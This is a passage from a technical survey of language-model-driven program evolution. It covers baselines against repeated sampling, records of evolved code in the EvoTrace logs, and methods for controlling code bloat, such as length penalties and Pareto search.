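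Beck and colleagues traced the poor result on sets to the starting program, which searched only integers below 250, although the best known sets contain numbers in the millions. With another model, no starting program and a hint about the size of the numbers, Hill Sampling reached 99 percent of AlphaEvolve's score, up from 96 percent. This is consistent with Gideoni and colleagues' finding that the problem's formulation is important. The two groups' results on prompts differ, because removing the expert hints did not hurt Hill Sampling on circle packing, though it did on Erdős' problem.

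They also added features of larger systems one at a time, such as showing several top programs, choosing dissimilar ones, keeping separate populations and reporting the output of the code. None gave a significant advantage, and most made the results worse. They ran these tests on Erdős' problem because it takes the fewest rounds, but a short search is also the least likely to get stuck and need variety. According to Beck and colleagues, *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) found that some components help but no fixed combination is best everywhere.

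### When keeping the best program prevents failure

Cozzuto's master's dissertation, *Capability-Bounded Code Evolution with Large Language Models* (2026), tested replay, adding earlier failures or examples to the model's prompt. In one experiment on finding short routes, replaying random examples reduced the average excess length on held-out problems from about 18 to 15 percent. The advantage did not carry over reliably to two related routing tasks. In a final test using three small OpenAI models on simple games and two routing tasks, no kind of replay reliably beat a search without replay on the same budget.

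In another of Cozzuto's experiments, a search won for an unexciting reason. The task was to plan delivery routes for vehicles with limited capacity. Each method had 20 runs, and the score was the excess cost over the best known solution, with a heavy penalty for invalid routes.

| Method | Runs with valid routes on all held-out problems | Average penalised excess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search that keeps the best program and replays examples | 20 of 20 | 0.17 |
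| Same budget, no memory | 3 of 20 | 2.93 |
| One program plus one repair | 5 of 20 | 5.29 |
| Clarke–Wright, a rule from 1964 | 20 of 20 | 0.07 |
| Nearest neighbour, a simpler rule | 20 of 20 | 0.27 |

The search's large lead over the other two learned methods comes from their invalid outputs, most of which weren't lists of routes. When the single repaired program was valid, its average excess was 0.07, better than the search's 0.17 and about equal to the old rule's. If each of its 15 failed runs had fallen back on the nearest-neighbour rule, the single repaired program would have averaged about 0.22. A check that replaced invalid programs with a safe default would therefore have closed most of the gap. PyVRP, a specialised solver, had an excess of only 0.006.

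### Random search without a language model

Two studies on quantum error-correcting codes tested whether a language model contributes more than random changes would. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026), a language model evolved formulas that generate codes for grids of different sizes. The study scored each method by adding up the largest number of logical qubits (units of protected information) that its codes could hold on each of eight grids.

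The language model reached a total of 704, while random search with an equal budget reached 299. A genetic algorithm working on the same kind of formula reached 1,037 with 14,000 evaluations, compared with the language model's 213,000. But the total doesn't measure how many errors a code can withstand, and the genetic algorithm had no feedback about that. On a measure that combines both qualities, the language model's best code scored 12, while the codes that another genetic algorithm found on two of the grids scored at most 4.

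In *Large-Language-Model Discovery of Quantum LDPC Codes through Structured Concept Evolution* (2026), every run with a language model beat every run of random mutation. Hill climbing without a language model was a stronger baseline. Two of the three language models beat every hill-climbing run on both objectives, but the weakest only roughly matched the better hill-climbing runs on one of them. A conventional search over a well-chosen representation is therefore a baseline worth including, even though it takes more work to set up.

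### A fair comparison

A test of whether evolution produces better spam filters than repeated sampling should give both methods the same model, task description, starting program, evaluator and time limit per program. The evaluator should reject invalid programs from both. If evolution's prompt contains expert advice, the sampling prompt should contain it too, and ideally each method should also be run without it.

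The methods should have equal budgets of whichever resource limits the search. Testing a spam filter takes almost no computing time, so each method should spend the same amount on tokens. When each test means training a robot or asking a language model 90 questions, an equal number of tests makes more sense. If the user needs an answer by tomorrow, the methods should have equal time, which helps repeated sampling because it can run in parallel.

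*TurboEvolve* (2026) uses a stricter version of this comparison. It asks the model for several programs in one request. To isolate the effect of asking for them together, its control requests each program separately, keeps the parent and other examples fixed, and matches the input tokens, output tokens and total tokens in turn.

Each method also needs several runs, since a single run can be lucky. Cozzuto used 20 pairs of runs in most experiments, gave both methods in a pair the same random settings, and reported a confidence interval for the difference. At the end, the researcher picks one program from each run by its validation score and scores it again on held-out messages. Gideoni and colleagues recommend at least 300 test questions for noisy tasks. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) reports that, on mathematical problems, tuning the numbers in an early program with an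 ordinary optimiser often matches the final result of a whole evolutionary run, so it makes sense to try this too.

### What remains open for classifiers

None of these controlled studies tests readable classifiers. In the mathematical problems, a packing that passes the evaluator is correct however many attempts it took, whereas a spam filter's validation score is only an estimate, and the best of many estimates tends to be too high.

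An advantage of repeated sampling is that the earlier bound for many candidates applies to it, as long as the validation messages stay out of the prompt. The bound does not apply to an evolutionary loop. With 2,000 sampled programs and 2,000 validation messages, the true error of the best program is at most 5.1 percentage points above its measured error, with 95 percent confidence. Evolution might still produce a better filter for new messages, but comparing validation scores cannot show this.

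Classification also seems to suit feedback, because a filter that handles one more kind of spam scores slightly higher and the next change can build on it. The results so far are mixed. Singhal and colleagues solved ten of 13 tasks exactly with five independent tries, but those tasks had exact rules. CLIPPER did better when the model wrote one rule at a time than when it wrote them all in a single prompt, though the single prompt used less computation. For features, Hao and colleagues found that a simple chain of requests overtook a more elaborate refinement method on validation data once both had used the same number of tokens.

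The Kaggle tests include three text classification tasks: detecting insults, detecting toxic comments and identifying authors. AIDE beat repeated sampling on all three, and sequential sampling beat AIDE only on toxic comments. However, these programs could train models on a graphics processor, so the results provide little evidence about short lists of rules.

The studies with simple baselines also compare only scores, not how easy the programs are to read. Readability may differ because each program from repeated sampling is written in one attempt, while an evolved program may contain code from dozens of earlier versions.

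## Records of search runs: how the code changes

Tracing how an evolved program came about requires a record of every version. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, by Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, provides such records in EvoTrace, a data set of 121 runs with 10,672 programs by five language models. The runs use four systems: OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, GEPA (in which a language model writes down lessons from earlier attempts) and EvoX (which changes its search strategy during a run). Six of the 16 tasks are mathematical problems in Python, such as packing circles. The other ten are the competitive programming problems of ALE-Bench LITE, with programs in C++. Each run lasted 100 rounds. EvoTrace records each program's parent, prompt and evaluator output, so the companion package EvoReplay can repeat any step.

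The final program was usually a few edits away from the starting one. Counting back from parent to parent, the median was six edits on the mathematical tasks and four on competitive programming. Most of the 100 rounds went into branches that the final program does not descend from. A reader with the log can therefore follow the final program's whole history by reading about six edits, though longer runs may have longer histories.

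### More lines, and many more numbers

On the mathematical tasks, the best program at the end of a run had a median of 1.33 times as many lines and 1.70 times as many numeric constants as the starting program. On competitive programming, both counts stayed about the same because the runs started from large programs and refined them in place.

The extra constants probably harm understanding more than the extra lines do, because the names in a new line and its position often hint at its purpose, while a number gives no such clue. For example, if a search changes the five-line spam filter so that a known sender subtracts 1.9 points instead of 3, a colleague's message with five links scores 3.1 instead of 2, and the program labels it spam. The program has the same number of lines, and a reader can still work out how it will label any message, but cannot tell whether 1.9 reflects something about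 colleagues or one odd message in the training data.

Comments don't always help a reader who has only the final program. One logged program uses simulated annealing, a search method that accepts many bad moves at first and fewer as a temperature setting falls. It sets the starting temperature to 0.15, with the comment "higher initial temperature for more exploration", and the cooling rate to 0.99992, with the comment "slightly slower cooling". Both comments are relative to an earlier version, which that reader doesn't have.

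### Nine kinds of edit

Pelleriti and colleagues sorted the edits into nine types and had a language model label each edit with one or more of them.

| Type | What changes | Example from the logs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperparameter tuning | Only numbers or settings | A new cooling rate |
| Local refinement | Part of an existing routine | A bonus added to a scoring formula |
| Architectural change | The core method | A formula replaces a search over many graph sizes |
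| Composition | A new part beside the old ones | An extra kind of move in a search |
| Efficiency | Speed, with the same results | A partial sort replaces a full one |
| Bug fix | A fault | A check that a helper function succeeded |
| Pruning | A part disappears | An optimiser loses its last phase |
| Refactor | Layout, with the same behaviour | A definition moves above its first use |
| External dependency | An imported library | JAX, a library for numerical computing |

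Hyperparameter tuning was the most common type of edit, but other types were more likely to raise the score. The odds of a higher score were 3.58 times as high for edits that changed the imported libraries, 1.61 times for efficiency edits and 1.55 times for architectural changes. If 10% of the remaining edits raised the score, an odds ratio of 3.58 would mean that about 28% of the library edits did.

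The 3.58 is the least reliable of these figures. It comes from only 104 edits, all of the one type where the language model's labels did not agree well enough with a human's. Across all nine types, the model and the human gave identical labels to 74.5 percent of 200 edits. Some of the gains may also come from repairing broken programs. The refactor in the table raised the score by 9,248 points without changing what the code is meant to do, probably because the earlier version did not compile.

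Tuning was 1.27 times as common on the path to the final program as among all edits, so final programs contain a disproportionate share of adjusted numbers. Composition adds parts without removing any. It was more common on mathematics than on competitive programming, which fits the growth in program length on mathematics.

### Lines that come back

Pelleriti and colleagues found that in the median run, about 30 percent of the added lines matched a line that the same lineage had already deleted, typically about five rounds earlier. In one run, the line that set the cooling rate to 0.99992 disappeared, came back a few rounds later, then disappeared and came back again.

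That figure overstates how often a run returns to a discarded idea. According to the paper's abstract, the lines are byte-identical, but according to an appendix, the count also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, and changes to comments or spacing. A common line such as `else:` could also match an earlier deletion by chance. The share rose during 118 of the 121 runs, but some rise is expected because deleted lines accumulate.

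Even so, the pattern should make a reader cautious about the numbers in a final program. The cooling rate might be 0.99992 because that value performed better than the alternatives, or because the search happened to be using it when a more important edit succeeded.

The model and the form of its answers affected how often the search merely changed numbers back and forth. On one competitive programming task, 44 percent of the changed lines repeated a deleted line with different numbers when Gemini 3 Flash wrote the edits, compared with 26 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. With DeepSeek's reasoning model, the share was 20 percent when it wrote edits and 2 percent when it rewrote the whole program each time. These figures come from only one task, but asking for complete rewrites is easy to try.

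### Repeating a breakthrough and tuning its numbers

Pelleriti and colleagues chose 36 moments when a run had set a new best score and, for each, gave a language model the same prompt ten more times. Nearly all the new programs ran, but almost none had the same text as the original. Their median score was 76 percent of the original's. Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the gain in score is broadly reproducible, but this doesn't follow. If the parent program scored 95 and the original 100, a replay that scores 76 is worse than the parent. The replays also show that many details of an evolved program have no particular reason behind them, since another answer to the same prompt would have had different ones.

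A second test separated each program's structure from its constants. A language model listed up to eight adjustable constants in a program, with a sensible range for each, and a script moved them into a labelled block at the top of the file. An ordinary optimiser then tried 24 settings, using earlier results to choose later ones (Bayesian optimisation). Tuning improved 22 of 36 programs taken from the middle of mathematical runs, left eight unchanged and made six worse. It matched or beat the run's final best score for 13 of the 15 programs where the two were compared. In one run on the Heilbronn problem, 100 rounds of evolution reached 0.521, while tuning an intermediate program reached 0.886.

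On mathematical tasks, a user could often stop the search early and let an optimiser set the numbers. The program would go through fewer edits and its adjustable numbers would all be in one place, but their values would still be unexplained. The rule weights in SLIPPER, whose boosting loop CLIPPER borrows, are easier to understand because a fixed formula computes each one from the cases that the rule covers.

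### Gains that vanish on hidden tests

The competitive programming problems have public tests, which the search uses as its evaluator, and private tests, which decide the real ranking. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 pairs of system and problem on the private tests. By their counts, the private score rose in nine cases, fell in nine and did not change in 12. Six of the nine losses were under 200 rating points, and a few were only one to three points. They write that two of the four systems lost private points on at least 30 percent of their problems, but by their counts it was three.

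On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 private rating points and ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610, although both had improved on the public tests. A person would have trouble seeing this difference in the code, because a constant that suits only the public tests looks like any other constant.

### Mutation without selection

In EvoTrace, the evaluator and the language model both shape the code. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, removed the evaluator. They had a model change a program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid result. The programs steer an agent around a grid in a tiny language. Here is an invented one:

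```
PROGN(IF(IS_HAZARD(LEFT), TURN_RIGHT, NO_OP),
      WHILE(IS_EMPTY(FORWARD), MOVE_FORWARD))
```

`PROGN` runs its parts in order. The agent first turns right if there is a hazard on its left, then moves forward while the square ahead is empty. Gurkan and colleagues also recorded each program's skeleton, which keeps `PROGN`, `IF` and `WHILE` but blanks out the actions, directions and tests. Replacing `TURN_RIGHT` with `TURN_LEFT` gives a new program with the same skeleton.

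The experiment used 150 chains with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 50 different wordings of the request. The median chain produced about ten skeletons in 300 steps, and 71 percent of the chains produced fewer than 100 different programs. Random mutation of the kind used in genetic programming produced about 270 programs and 143 skeletons. Many of the model's chains ended up alternating between a few versions, as the cooling rate did in EvoTrace.

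The number of skeletons depended heavily on the wording of the request. "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" led to an average of 140 skeletons, and "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" led to 1.7, so part of the lack of variety comes from the model following the request. The number also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs with one skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs with 225 skeletons, but there was only one chain for each pair of model and request.

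A narrow range of structures makes a search more likely to miss a good program, but it may help readers, since a program with a familiar structure is easier to follow than a random one. Gurkan and colleagues note that the results may not carry over to ordinary programming languages, which models have seen far more often.

### Final programs twice as long

In *InferenceEvolve*, Wang, Zhao and Chen (2026) used OpenEvolve to write programs that estimate treatment effects, such as the effect of job training on earnings. They compared 96 evolved programs with 28 that language models had written without search. The evolved programs had a median length of 104 lines, compared with 54 for the others. A second group, evolved without access to the true effects, had a median of 119.5 lines.

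Wang and colleagues also had three language models describe each program in a paragraph, as the methods section of a scientific article would. The length of these descriptions is a better guide than a line count to how much a reader has to understand, because they leave out routine code. The median description grew from 172.5 words to 263, so by this measure the evolved programs were about one and a half times as complicated as the others, although their code was almost twice as long.

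The longer programs were also more accurate. They were tested on simulated cases that the search had not used, based on data about premature infants. The typical error in estimating each child's benefit from a treatment averaged 1.39 for the evolved programs, compared with 2.41 for the best standard method.

A statistician would recognise much of the code. Over the first 20 rounds, the programs became more similar to published examples of standard methods, and after that the similarity stayed level. The additions are harder to justify. One of the best programs for the infant data makes two estimates of each child's benefit and averages them. The starting program weighted the two by the share of children who had received the treatment, but the evolved one uses

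weight = share + 0.1 × (distance − 0.5)

where distance runs from 0 to 1 and measures how unusual the child's characteristics are. If the share is 0.2 and the distance is 0.9, the weight is 0.24. The adjustment can never exceed 0.05 in either direction. Anyone can calculate it, but nothing in the formula explains why unusual children need a different weight, or why the factor is 0.1. It resembles what Creel calls a kludge.

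### Complexity over the course of a run

In *Code Evolution Graphs*, van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues (2025) drew each run as a graph to see when such complexity appears. Each program is a point, positioned by its place in the run and its length in tokens, and a line joins it to its parent. They studied EoH and LLaMEA, a system in which the model writes complete optimisation algorithms. In LLaMEA's runs the programs tended to get longer, especially with GPT-4o.

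More complex programs scored better on general optimisation problems and bin packing, but simpler ones did better at finding short routes. The positive correlations do not establish that complexity helps, because programs tend to become both longer and better during a run, so length and score would rise together even if the extra code contributed nothing. On the route problem, one version of LLaMEA found a nearly optimal heuristic within 20 attempts and did not improve on it. If a search like this keeps its best program, any later growth in code appears only in the candidates it discards.

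A later system, *LLaMEA-SAGE* (van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2026), uses the correlations to steer the search. It fits boosted trees that predict a program's score from features of its code, finds the most influential feature, and tells the language model to increase or decrease it. In a test on five simple functions, it almost always told the model to increase a feature, most often the number of parameters or the number of separate paths through the code. This is the opposite of parsimony pressure. The guided search improved faster on average than the unguided one, but the two ended with similar scores, and with five runs each the difference in speed was not statistically significant. The researchers warn that the preference for complexity is specific to this benchmark.

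In other logs, the code grows little or even shrinks. In *CodeEvolve*, score and code length were unrelated on the problem of packing 32 circles and had a modest positive correlation on two harder problems. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) describes programs that control a machine. When the budget rose from 45 requests to 200, the success rate rose from 40 to 70 percent and the code shrank from 80 lines to 59.

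### Optimisers and classifiers

EvoTrace contains no classifiers, so it doesn't show whether they accumulate unexplained numbers at the same rate as the programs in its logs. Classifiers need fewer of the numbers that control a search, such as cooling rates and restart counts. But unexplained numbers would matter more in a classifier, where a constant can decide whether a person gets a loan and nobody can check the answer by looking at it. EvoTrace's mathematical programs output something that the evaluator can check directly, such as a packing of circles, so nobody has to understand the cooling rate to trust the result.

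The programs in *Code evolution for link prediction in complex networks* (2026) are closer to classifiers, since they predict which pairs of nodes in a network are connected. The search scores them by ROC AUC, and new best scores became rarer as the run went on. Before joining the others, a new program had to pass an automatic code checker, which can reject faulty code but does not test whether a person would understand the program.

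Counting lines has the same weakness. The body of the five-line spam filter also fits on one line:

```python
return 2 * ("prize" in msg.text) + msg.links - 3 * msg.sender_known >= 3
```

This version gives the same answers with the same three numbers, and a log would record a large reduction in length. Most people would find the longer version easier to read.

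## Experiments on keeping evolved code short

Bloat was a problem in genetic programming long before language models wrote code. In the early 1990s, researchers noticed that the average program in a population would stay about the same length for some generations and then grow quickly, usually without a matching rise in score. Not all growth is bloat, since a search that starts from tiny random programs has to lengthen them before they can do anything useful. But bloated programs run more slowly, are harder to understand and may do worse on new cases. When a language model edits the programs, bloat also costs money, because longer parent programs add more tokens to the prompt.

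### Why randomly edited programs grow

Genetic programming usually stores a program as a tree. In program C for loading vans, `-1 * (room - parcel) + 0 * parcel`, the plus sign is at the top and the two products are below it. Crossover replaces a branch of the tree.

One theory is that useless code protects useful code. If a random change turns `0 * parcel` into `0 * room`, program C still works, but almost any change to `parcel - room` breaks program B. C therefore has more working offspring than B, even though both make the same decisions.

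*The Struggle for Existence* (Stevenson, 2023) simulates agents that look for food on a grid. Each agent runs a short program of instructions to look, move or reproduce, and a program spreads when its agents gather enough food to reproduce. In one setting, every agent died after its first turn, so only the first two instructions ran. One offspring in 30 had a mutation at a random place in its program. In a program of 20 instructions, a mutation has a one in ten chance of hitting either of the two that run.

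A two-instruction program dominated this population for about 20,000 generations, until longer programs that began with the same two instructions displaced it. When Stevenson gave each instruction its own chance of mutating, so that extra length no longer protected the working part, the longer programs had no advantage. In settings where the extra instructions ran and used up an agent's turn, bloated programs lost out.

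Removal bias is a second cause of code growth. Useless code tends to be in small branches near the bottom of the tree. When crossover cuts out one of these, the score stays the same, and the branch that replaces it is usually bigger. Cutting out a large branch is more likely to remove something important, and selection then eliminates the damaged program. The surviving programs are therefore longer on average. Soule tested both causes on three problems in a dissertation on code growth. Protection caused some of the growth but not all of it, and removal bias was strong enough to explain the rest.

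Another theory is that evolved programs grow because there are far more long programs than short ones. Beyond a certain length, the share of programs that reach any given score hardly changes with length, so long programs also outnumber short ones at each score. Program B, for example, has endless longer equivalents, such as `parcel - room + 0` and `parcel - room + 0 + 0`, and very few shorter ones. A search that accepts equal scores will tend to drift towards the longer ones.

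According to a later theory, crossover produces many tiny programs, some with only one element. These almost always fail, so the programs that become parents are longer than average.

Runaway growth is not inevitable. *Bounding Bloat in Genetic Programming* (2018) analyses a search that keeps a single program, changes it at random and accepts any change that doesn't lower the score. On two simple artificial problems, the program exceeds the necessary size only by a factor that grows very slowly with the size of the problem. The analysis also suggests limiting growth by making deletions more likely than insertions. The equivalent in a search with a language model would be to increase the share of EoH's requests that ask the model to remove redundant parts.

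### Which causes remain with a language model

Removal bias and the theory about tiny programs both depend on random cuts, which a language model does not make. Protection probably matters less too, since a model that reads program C can identify `0 * parcel` as having no effect and is unlikely to edit only that part.

The counting argument still applies, because it depends on the evaluator. If B and C get the same score, the search has no reason to return from C to B. But a language model doesn't draw evenly from all possible programs, so its writing habits also matter. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-Meta-SR* that language models tend to write overly long or intricate code during a search. They also warn about combining parents by putting both in the child, with a test that chooses between them for each case. If every child contained two whole parents, 20-line programs would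 have 640-line descendants after five generations.

A further reason to add code in optimisation is that a program that runs two methods and returns the better packing can't do worse than either method alone, if it has enough time. Deleting a method can make the result worse. This may be part of why EvoTrace's programs grew on the mathematical tasks. Adding a rule to a classifier can lower its score, because the classifier can't check which of two conflicting labels is right.

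Repeated sampling avoids the accumulation altogether, and Singhal and colleagues report that their programs were often compact.

### Limits, in the evaluator and in the prompt

The simplest way to keep evolved code short is a hard limit, such as 50 lines. When a program exceeded the limit, many early systems put its parent back into the population instead. Parents close to the limit were then copied often, because their offspring were the most likely to exceed it, and the population filled up with programs just under the limit. Giving the oversized program a score of zero, or asking for another one, avoids this. The limit also has to leave room for a good program, and nobody knows in advance how long that will be. A common rule of thumb is to estimate the length of the shortest possible solution and add 50 to 200 percent.

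The user can also state the limit in the language model's prompt to avoid using tokens on programs that the search will discard, but the model may not comply. The prompt in LLM-Meta-SR set a limit of 30 lines, but the best programs were typically between 40 and 50 lines long.

*Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2026) included "Use up to 3 features" in its prompt. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B consistently followed this limit, but the methods that Claude evolved did better on new data. Because this compares two different models, it can't isolate the effect of the limit. Huynh and colleagues' DNA trees give a cleaner estimate, since the same system lost between one and five points of accuracy when prompted to use simple features.

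### A penalty for length

A penalty subtracts something from the score for each line:

penalised score = score − c × length

The effect of the penalty depends on c, the amount subtracted per line. Suppose a population has four spam filters of 20, 40, 60 and 80 lines, with scores of 0.70, 0.74, 0.76 and 0.80. With c = 0.0001, the penalty is too small to change the ranking, and the 80-line filter stays first. With c = 0.01, the penalised scores are 0.50, 0.34, 0.16 and 0.00, so the search will favour ever shorter and less accurate filters.

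Poli and McPhee (2008), in *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming*, worked out how to calculate c from the population itself. Suppose a program's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score. The average length of the parents is then the average of length × score, divided by the average score. Subtracting the average length of the whole population gives the change that selection causes:

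change in average length = Cov(length, score) / average score

Cov is the covariance of program length and score, the average product of each program's deviations from the two means. It is positive when longer programs tend to score higher. The equation is a case of Price's theorem, which biologists use to describe how selection changes a trait.

For the four filters, the lengths deviate from their mean of 50 by −30, −10, 10 and 30, and the scores deviate from their mean of 0.75 by −0.05, −0.01, 0.01 and 0.05. The products are 1.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.5, so the covariance is 3.2 / 4 = 0.8. Selection alone therefore lengthens the average filter by 0.8 / 0.75 = 1.07 lines per generation.

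The penalty replaces the score in this equation with score − c × length. The covariance becomes

Cov(length, score) − c × Var(length)

where Var is the variance, the average squared deviation from the mean length. To stop the growth, this must be zero, which gives

c = Cov(length, score) / Var(length)

The squared deviations are 900, 100, 100 and 900, so the variance is 500 and c = 0.8 / 500 = 0.0016.

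| Length | Score | Penalty | Penalised score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.032 | 0.668 |
| 40 | 0.74 | 0.064 | 0.676 |
| 60 | 0.76 | 0.096 | 0.664 |
| 80 | 0.80 | 0.128 | 0.672 |

The 40-line filter now ranks first and the 80-line filter second. The formula for c also gives the slope of the straight line that best predicts score from length, so the penalty favors programs that score higher than the line predicts for their length. The line predicts 0.734 for the 40-line filter, and it scores 0.740. The 60-line filter scores higher than the 40-line filter but falls 0.006 below the line.

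The search recalculates c in every generation. Poli and McPhee could keep the average length close to a target, and let it grow in some phases of a run and shrink in others.

Their formula assumes that mutation and crossover leave the average length unchanged, which is unlikely when a language model writes the programs. Suppose each child is five lines longer than its parent on average. With c = 0.0016, the parents still average 50 lines, but their children average 55. To hold the average at 50, the parents must average 45. The same algebra then gives

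c = (Cov + 5 × average score) / (Var + 5 × average length)

which is (0.8 + 3.75) / (500 + 250), or about 0.0061. This is almost four times the original penalty, and the 20-line filter comes first. The more a model pads its programs, the more accuracy the search has to give up to keep the length constant, so it makes sense to discourage padding in the prompt as well. FunSearch and EoH also choose parents by other rules, so either would need its own version of the formula.

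Length penalties have had mixed results in genetic programming. Soule and Foster (1998) found that a penalty often lowered average performance because a minority of populations failed. For example, if eight runs out of ten reach 0.80 and two reach only 0.20, the average is 0.68, lower than that of a method that always reaches 0.75. But a user who can do ten runs and keep the filter with the best validation score would still prefer the penalty.

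The Tarpeian method takes less computation because it gives a score of zero to a random share of the programs that are longer than average, without running them. This would save little time on spam filters, which can be tested almost instantly, but more when each test means training a robot.

### Breaking ties by length

A gentler rule keeps the shorter of two programs only when their scores are equal. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) reports that, on a simple artificial problem of size n, a search with this rule finds the shortest perfect program in a number of steps proportional to the sum of the starting program's length and n log n. FunSearch uses a similar rule inside its clusters.

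The rule works only if ties are common. Ties between filters are frequent because accuracy on 200 messages can take only 201 values, whereas two circle packings almost never have exactly the same score. The rule could therefore help more with classifiers than with the mathematical problems in most studies of program search.

Preferring the shorter of two programs with equal scores can also do harm. *Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover* (2018) constructs a problem in which the score rises only after a program has gained several new pieces, each useless by itself. The pieces can build up by chance without this rule, but with it the search tends to discard each one before the next arrives. A spam filter could face the same problem if it needed both a list of suspicious web addresses and a line that checks the list. Random mutation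 would have to add the two separately, but a language model can write both in one edit, so the rule is probably less harmful in that case.

### Ranking on two measures at once

The user can also avoid choosing c by running a search that keeps the Pareto front and picking a program length at the end. The Pareto front is the set of programs that no other program dominates. One program dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. None of the four filters dominates another, since each longer one scores higher. A fifth filter with 70 lines and a score of 0.75 would be dominated by the 60-line filter, which is shorter and more accurate.

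*Multi-objective Evolution of Heuristic Using Large Language Model* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces MEoH, a search that uses EoH's requests but scores each heuristic on both solution quality and running time. To decide which heuristics to keep, MEoH gives each one a second score, which is minus the sum of its similarities to the heuristics that dominate it. Similarity, between 0 and 1, is the share of branches that match when both programs are written as trees. An undominated heuristic gets 0, one dominated only by a near copy might get −0.9, and one dominated only by a quite different heuristic might get −0.2. MEoH keeps the highest scorers, so a weak heuristic with an original idea can outlast a weak copy.

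The gap in the table is the percentage by which a heuristic's result exceeds either the lower bound on the number of bins or the length of the best known route. All three methods used GPT-3.5, and the bin-packing rows are averages over three problem sizes.

| Task | FunSearch | EoH | MEoH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bins of capacity 100 | 2.24%, 66 s | 0.56%, 170 s | 0.71%, 20 s |
| Bins of capacity 500 | 43.6%, 87 s | 0.11%, 218 s | 0.41%, 7 s |
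| Routes through 100 cities | 0.100%, 1.5 s | 0.113%, 22 s | 0.109%, 1.4 s |
| Routes through 1,000 cities | 2.34%, 161 s | 2.52%, 263 s | 4.21%, 27 s |

MEoH's heuristics were much faster than EoH's, with little loss of quality on most tasks but a clear loss on the longest routes. On bin-packing problems of the size used in the search, MEoH's gap was also larger, at 1.39 percent against EoH's 0.75 percent. Stopping a route heuristic early makes it faster, so Yao and colleagues tested whether this would work just as well. With a tenth of the usual steps, EoH's best heuristic was slower and worse than every heuristic on MEoH's front.

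However, running time is a poor measure of code length. One short line can start a loop that runs for minutes, and a fast heuristic can have dozens of special cases. Yao and colleagues list readability among the criteria that other search methods leave out, but their main experiments measure only quality and running time.

*Pareto-Grid-Guided Large Language Models for Fast and High-Quality Heuristics Design* (2025) criticises an earlier multi-objective search for failing to separate heuristics that have the same logic but different code. MEoH's scoring rule has this weakness because it penalises similarity only when one program dominates the other. If one version of an idea is slightly faster and another gives slightly better results, both score 0 and stay. If code length were the second objective, the Pareto front could fill up with versions of one filter, each slightly longer and slightly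 more accurate than the last.

*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) evolves programs that summarise what an agent has seen so far. It aims to shrink the summary without reducing the agent's success, so the code itself can be long. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) uses a language model to write many Python programs that could explain an agent's behaviour, and the goal is to find the smallest one that predicts the agent's next action. This follows the mathematician Ray Solomonoff's argument that the best model of some observations is the shortest program that generates them.

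### LLM-Meta-SR's bloat control

LLM-Meta-SR tests most directly whether bloat control works with a language model. It uses symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a table of numbers. Genetic programming evolves the formulas, and code called a selection operator selects which ones become parents. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 Mini or GPT-5 Mini evolve that operator. They scored each operator by running a whole formula search with it on each of four data sets and averaging R², the share of the variation that the best formula explains.

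Bloat control combines the 30-line limit in the prompt with a survival step like MEoH's that uses line count instead of running time. The system also gives the model expert advice about good operators and pairs parents with complementary strengths. Zhang and colleagues removed these parts in different combinations. The table gives median results for the best operator from each of three runs.

| Version | Score, GPT-4.1 Mini | Lines | Score, GPT-5 Mini | Lines |
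| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 0.86 | 48 | 0.86 | 47 |
| No pairing | 0.84 | 43 | 0.85 | 50 |
| No pairing or bloat control | 0.84 | 80 | 0.85 | 124 |
| No advice | 0.79 | 55 | 0.83 | 43 |
| No advice or pairing | 0.75 | 41 | 0.81 | 36 |
| No advice, pairing or bloat control | 0.75 | 222 | 0.80 | 211 |

No version removes only bloat control, but comparing the second row with the third, and the fifth with the sixth, isolates its effect. Without it, the code was 1.9 to 5.9 times as long, and the score was the same or 0.01 lower. Zhang and colleagues say that bloat control also makes the search more effective. It may speed up the search, but the final scores hardly differ. The 222 lines in the last row come from the only GPT-4.1 Mini run that finished within 24 hours. The expert advice also kept the code shorter when there was no bloat control, and it affected the score much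 more than anything else did.

These scores come from the data sets that guided the search, so they don't show whether the shorter operators also do better on new data. But Zhang and colleagues tested their best operator on 116 other data sets. It was significantly better than DALex, the strongest operator designed by experts, on 43 of them, worse on 13 and no different on 60.

That operator also favours short formulas. It picks the first parent by its error on part of the data, breaking ties by complexity, and adds a complexity penalty when choosing the second. The resulting formulas were smaller and more accurate than those from AutoLex and CPS, two of the best expert operators. Some of the length that a search adds is therefore not needed for accuracy, in formulas as well as in code.

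### Cleaning up after the search

The user can shorten the final program without changing the search. In a deletion test, a script removes one line, runs the program on validation data and restores the line if the score falls. It repeats this until every remaining deletion would lower the score. For a 50-line filter, one pass takes 50 runs, which is far less computation than the search uses. The order of the deletions can affect the result, because when two lines do the same job, the script can remove either but not both.

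The script can delete a useful line that rarely matters. If a line affects one message in 1,000, there is an 82 percent chance that it affects none of 200 validation messages. The script would then delete the line, even if it prevents a crash on empty messages. A person should therefore read the list of deletions, which is much shorter than the program.

A language model can also rewrite the program to merge repeated steps and use clearer names. The user can check the new version by running both programs on thousands of inputs and comparing their outputs. The inputs can include unlabelled and artificial ones, because the check doesn't need correct answers. Matching outputs on these inputs don't prove that the programs agree on every input.

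If the search resumes after a clean-up, the deleted lines may return, as they often did in EvoTrace. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* suggests filters that detect such lines, or prompts that list the lines deleted in earlier versions.

### Short code and dense code

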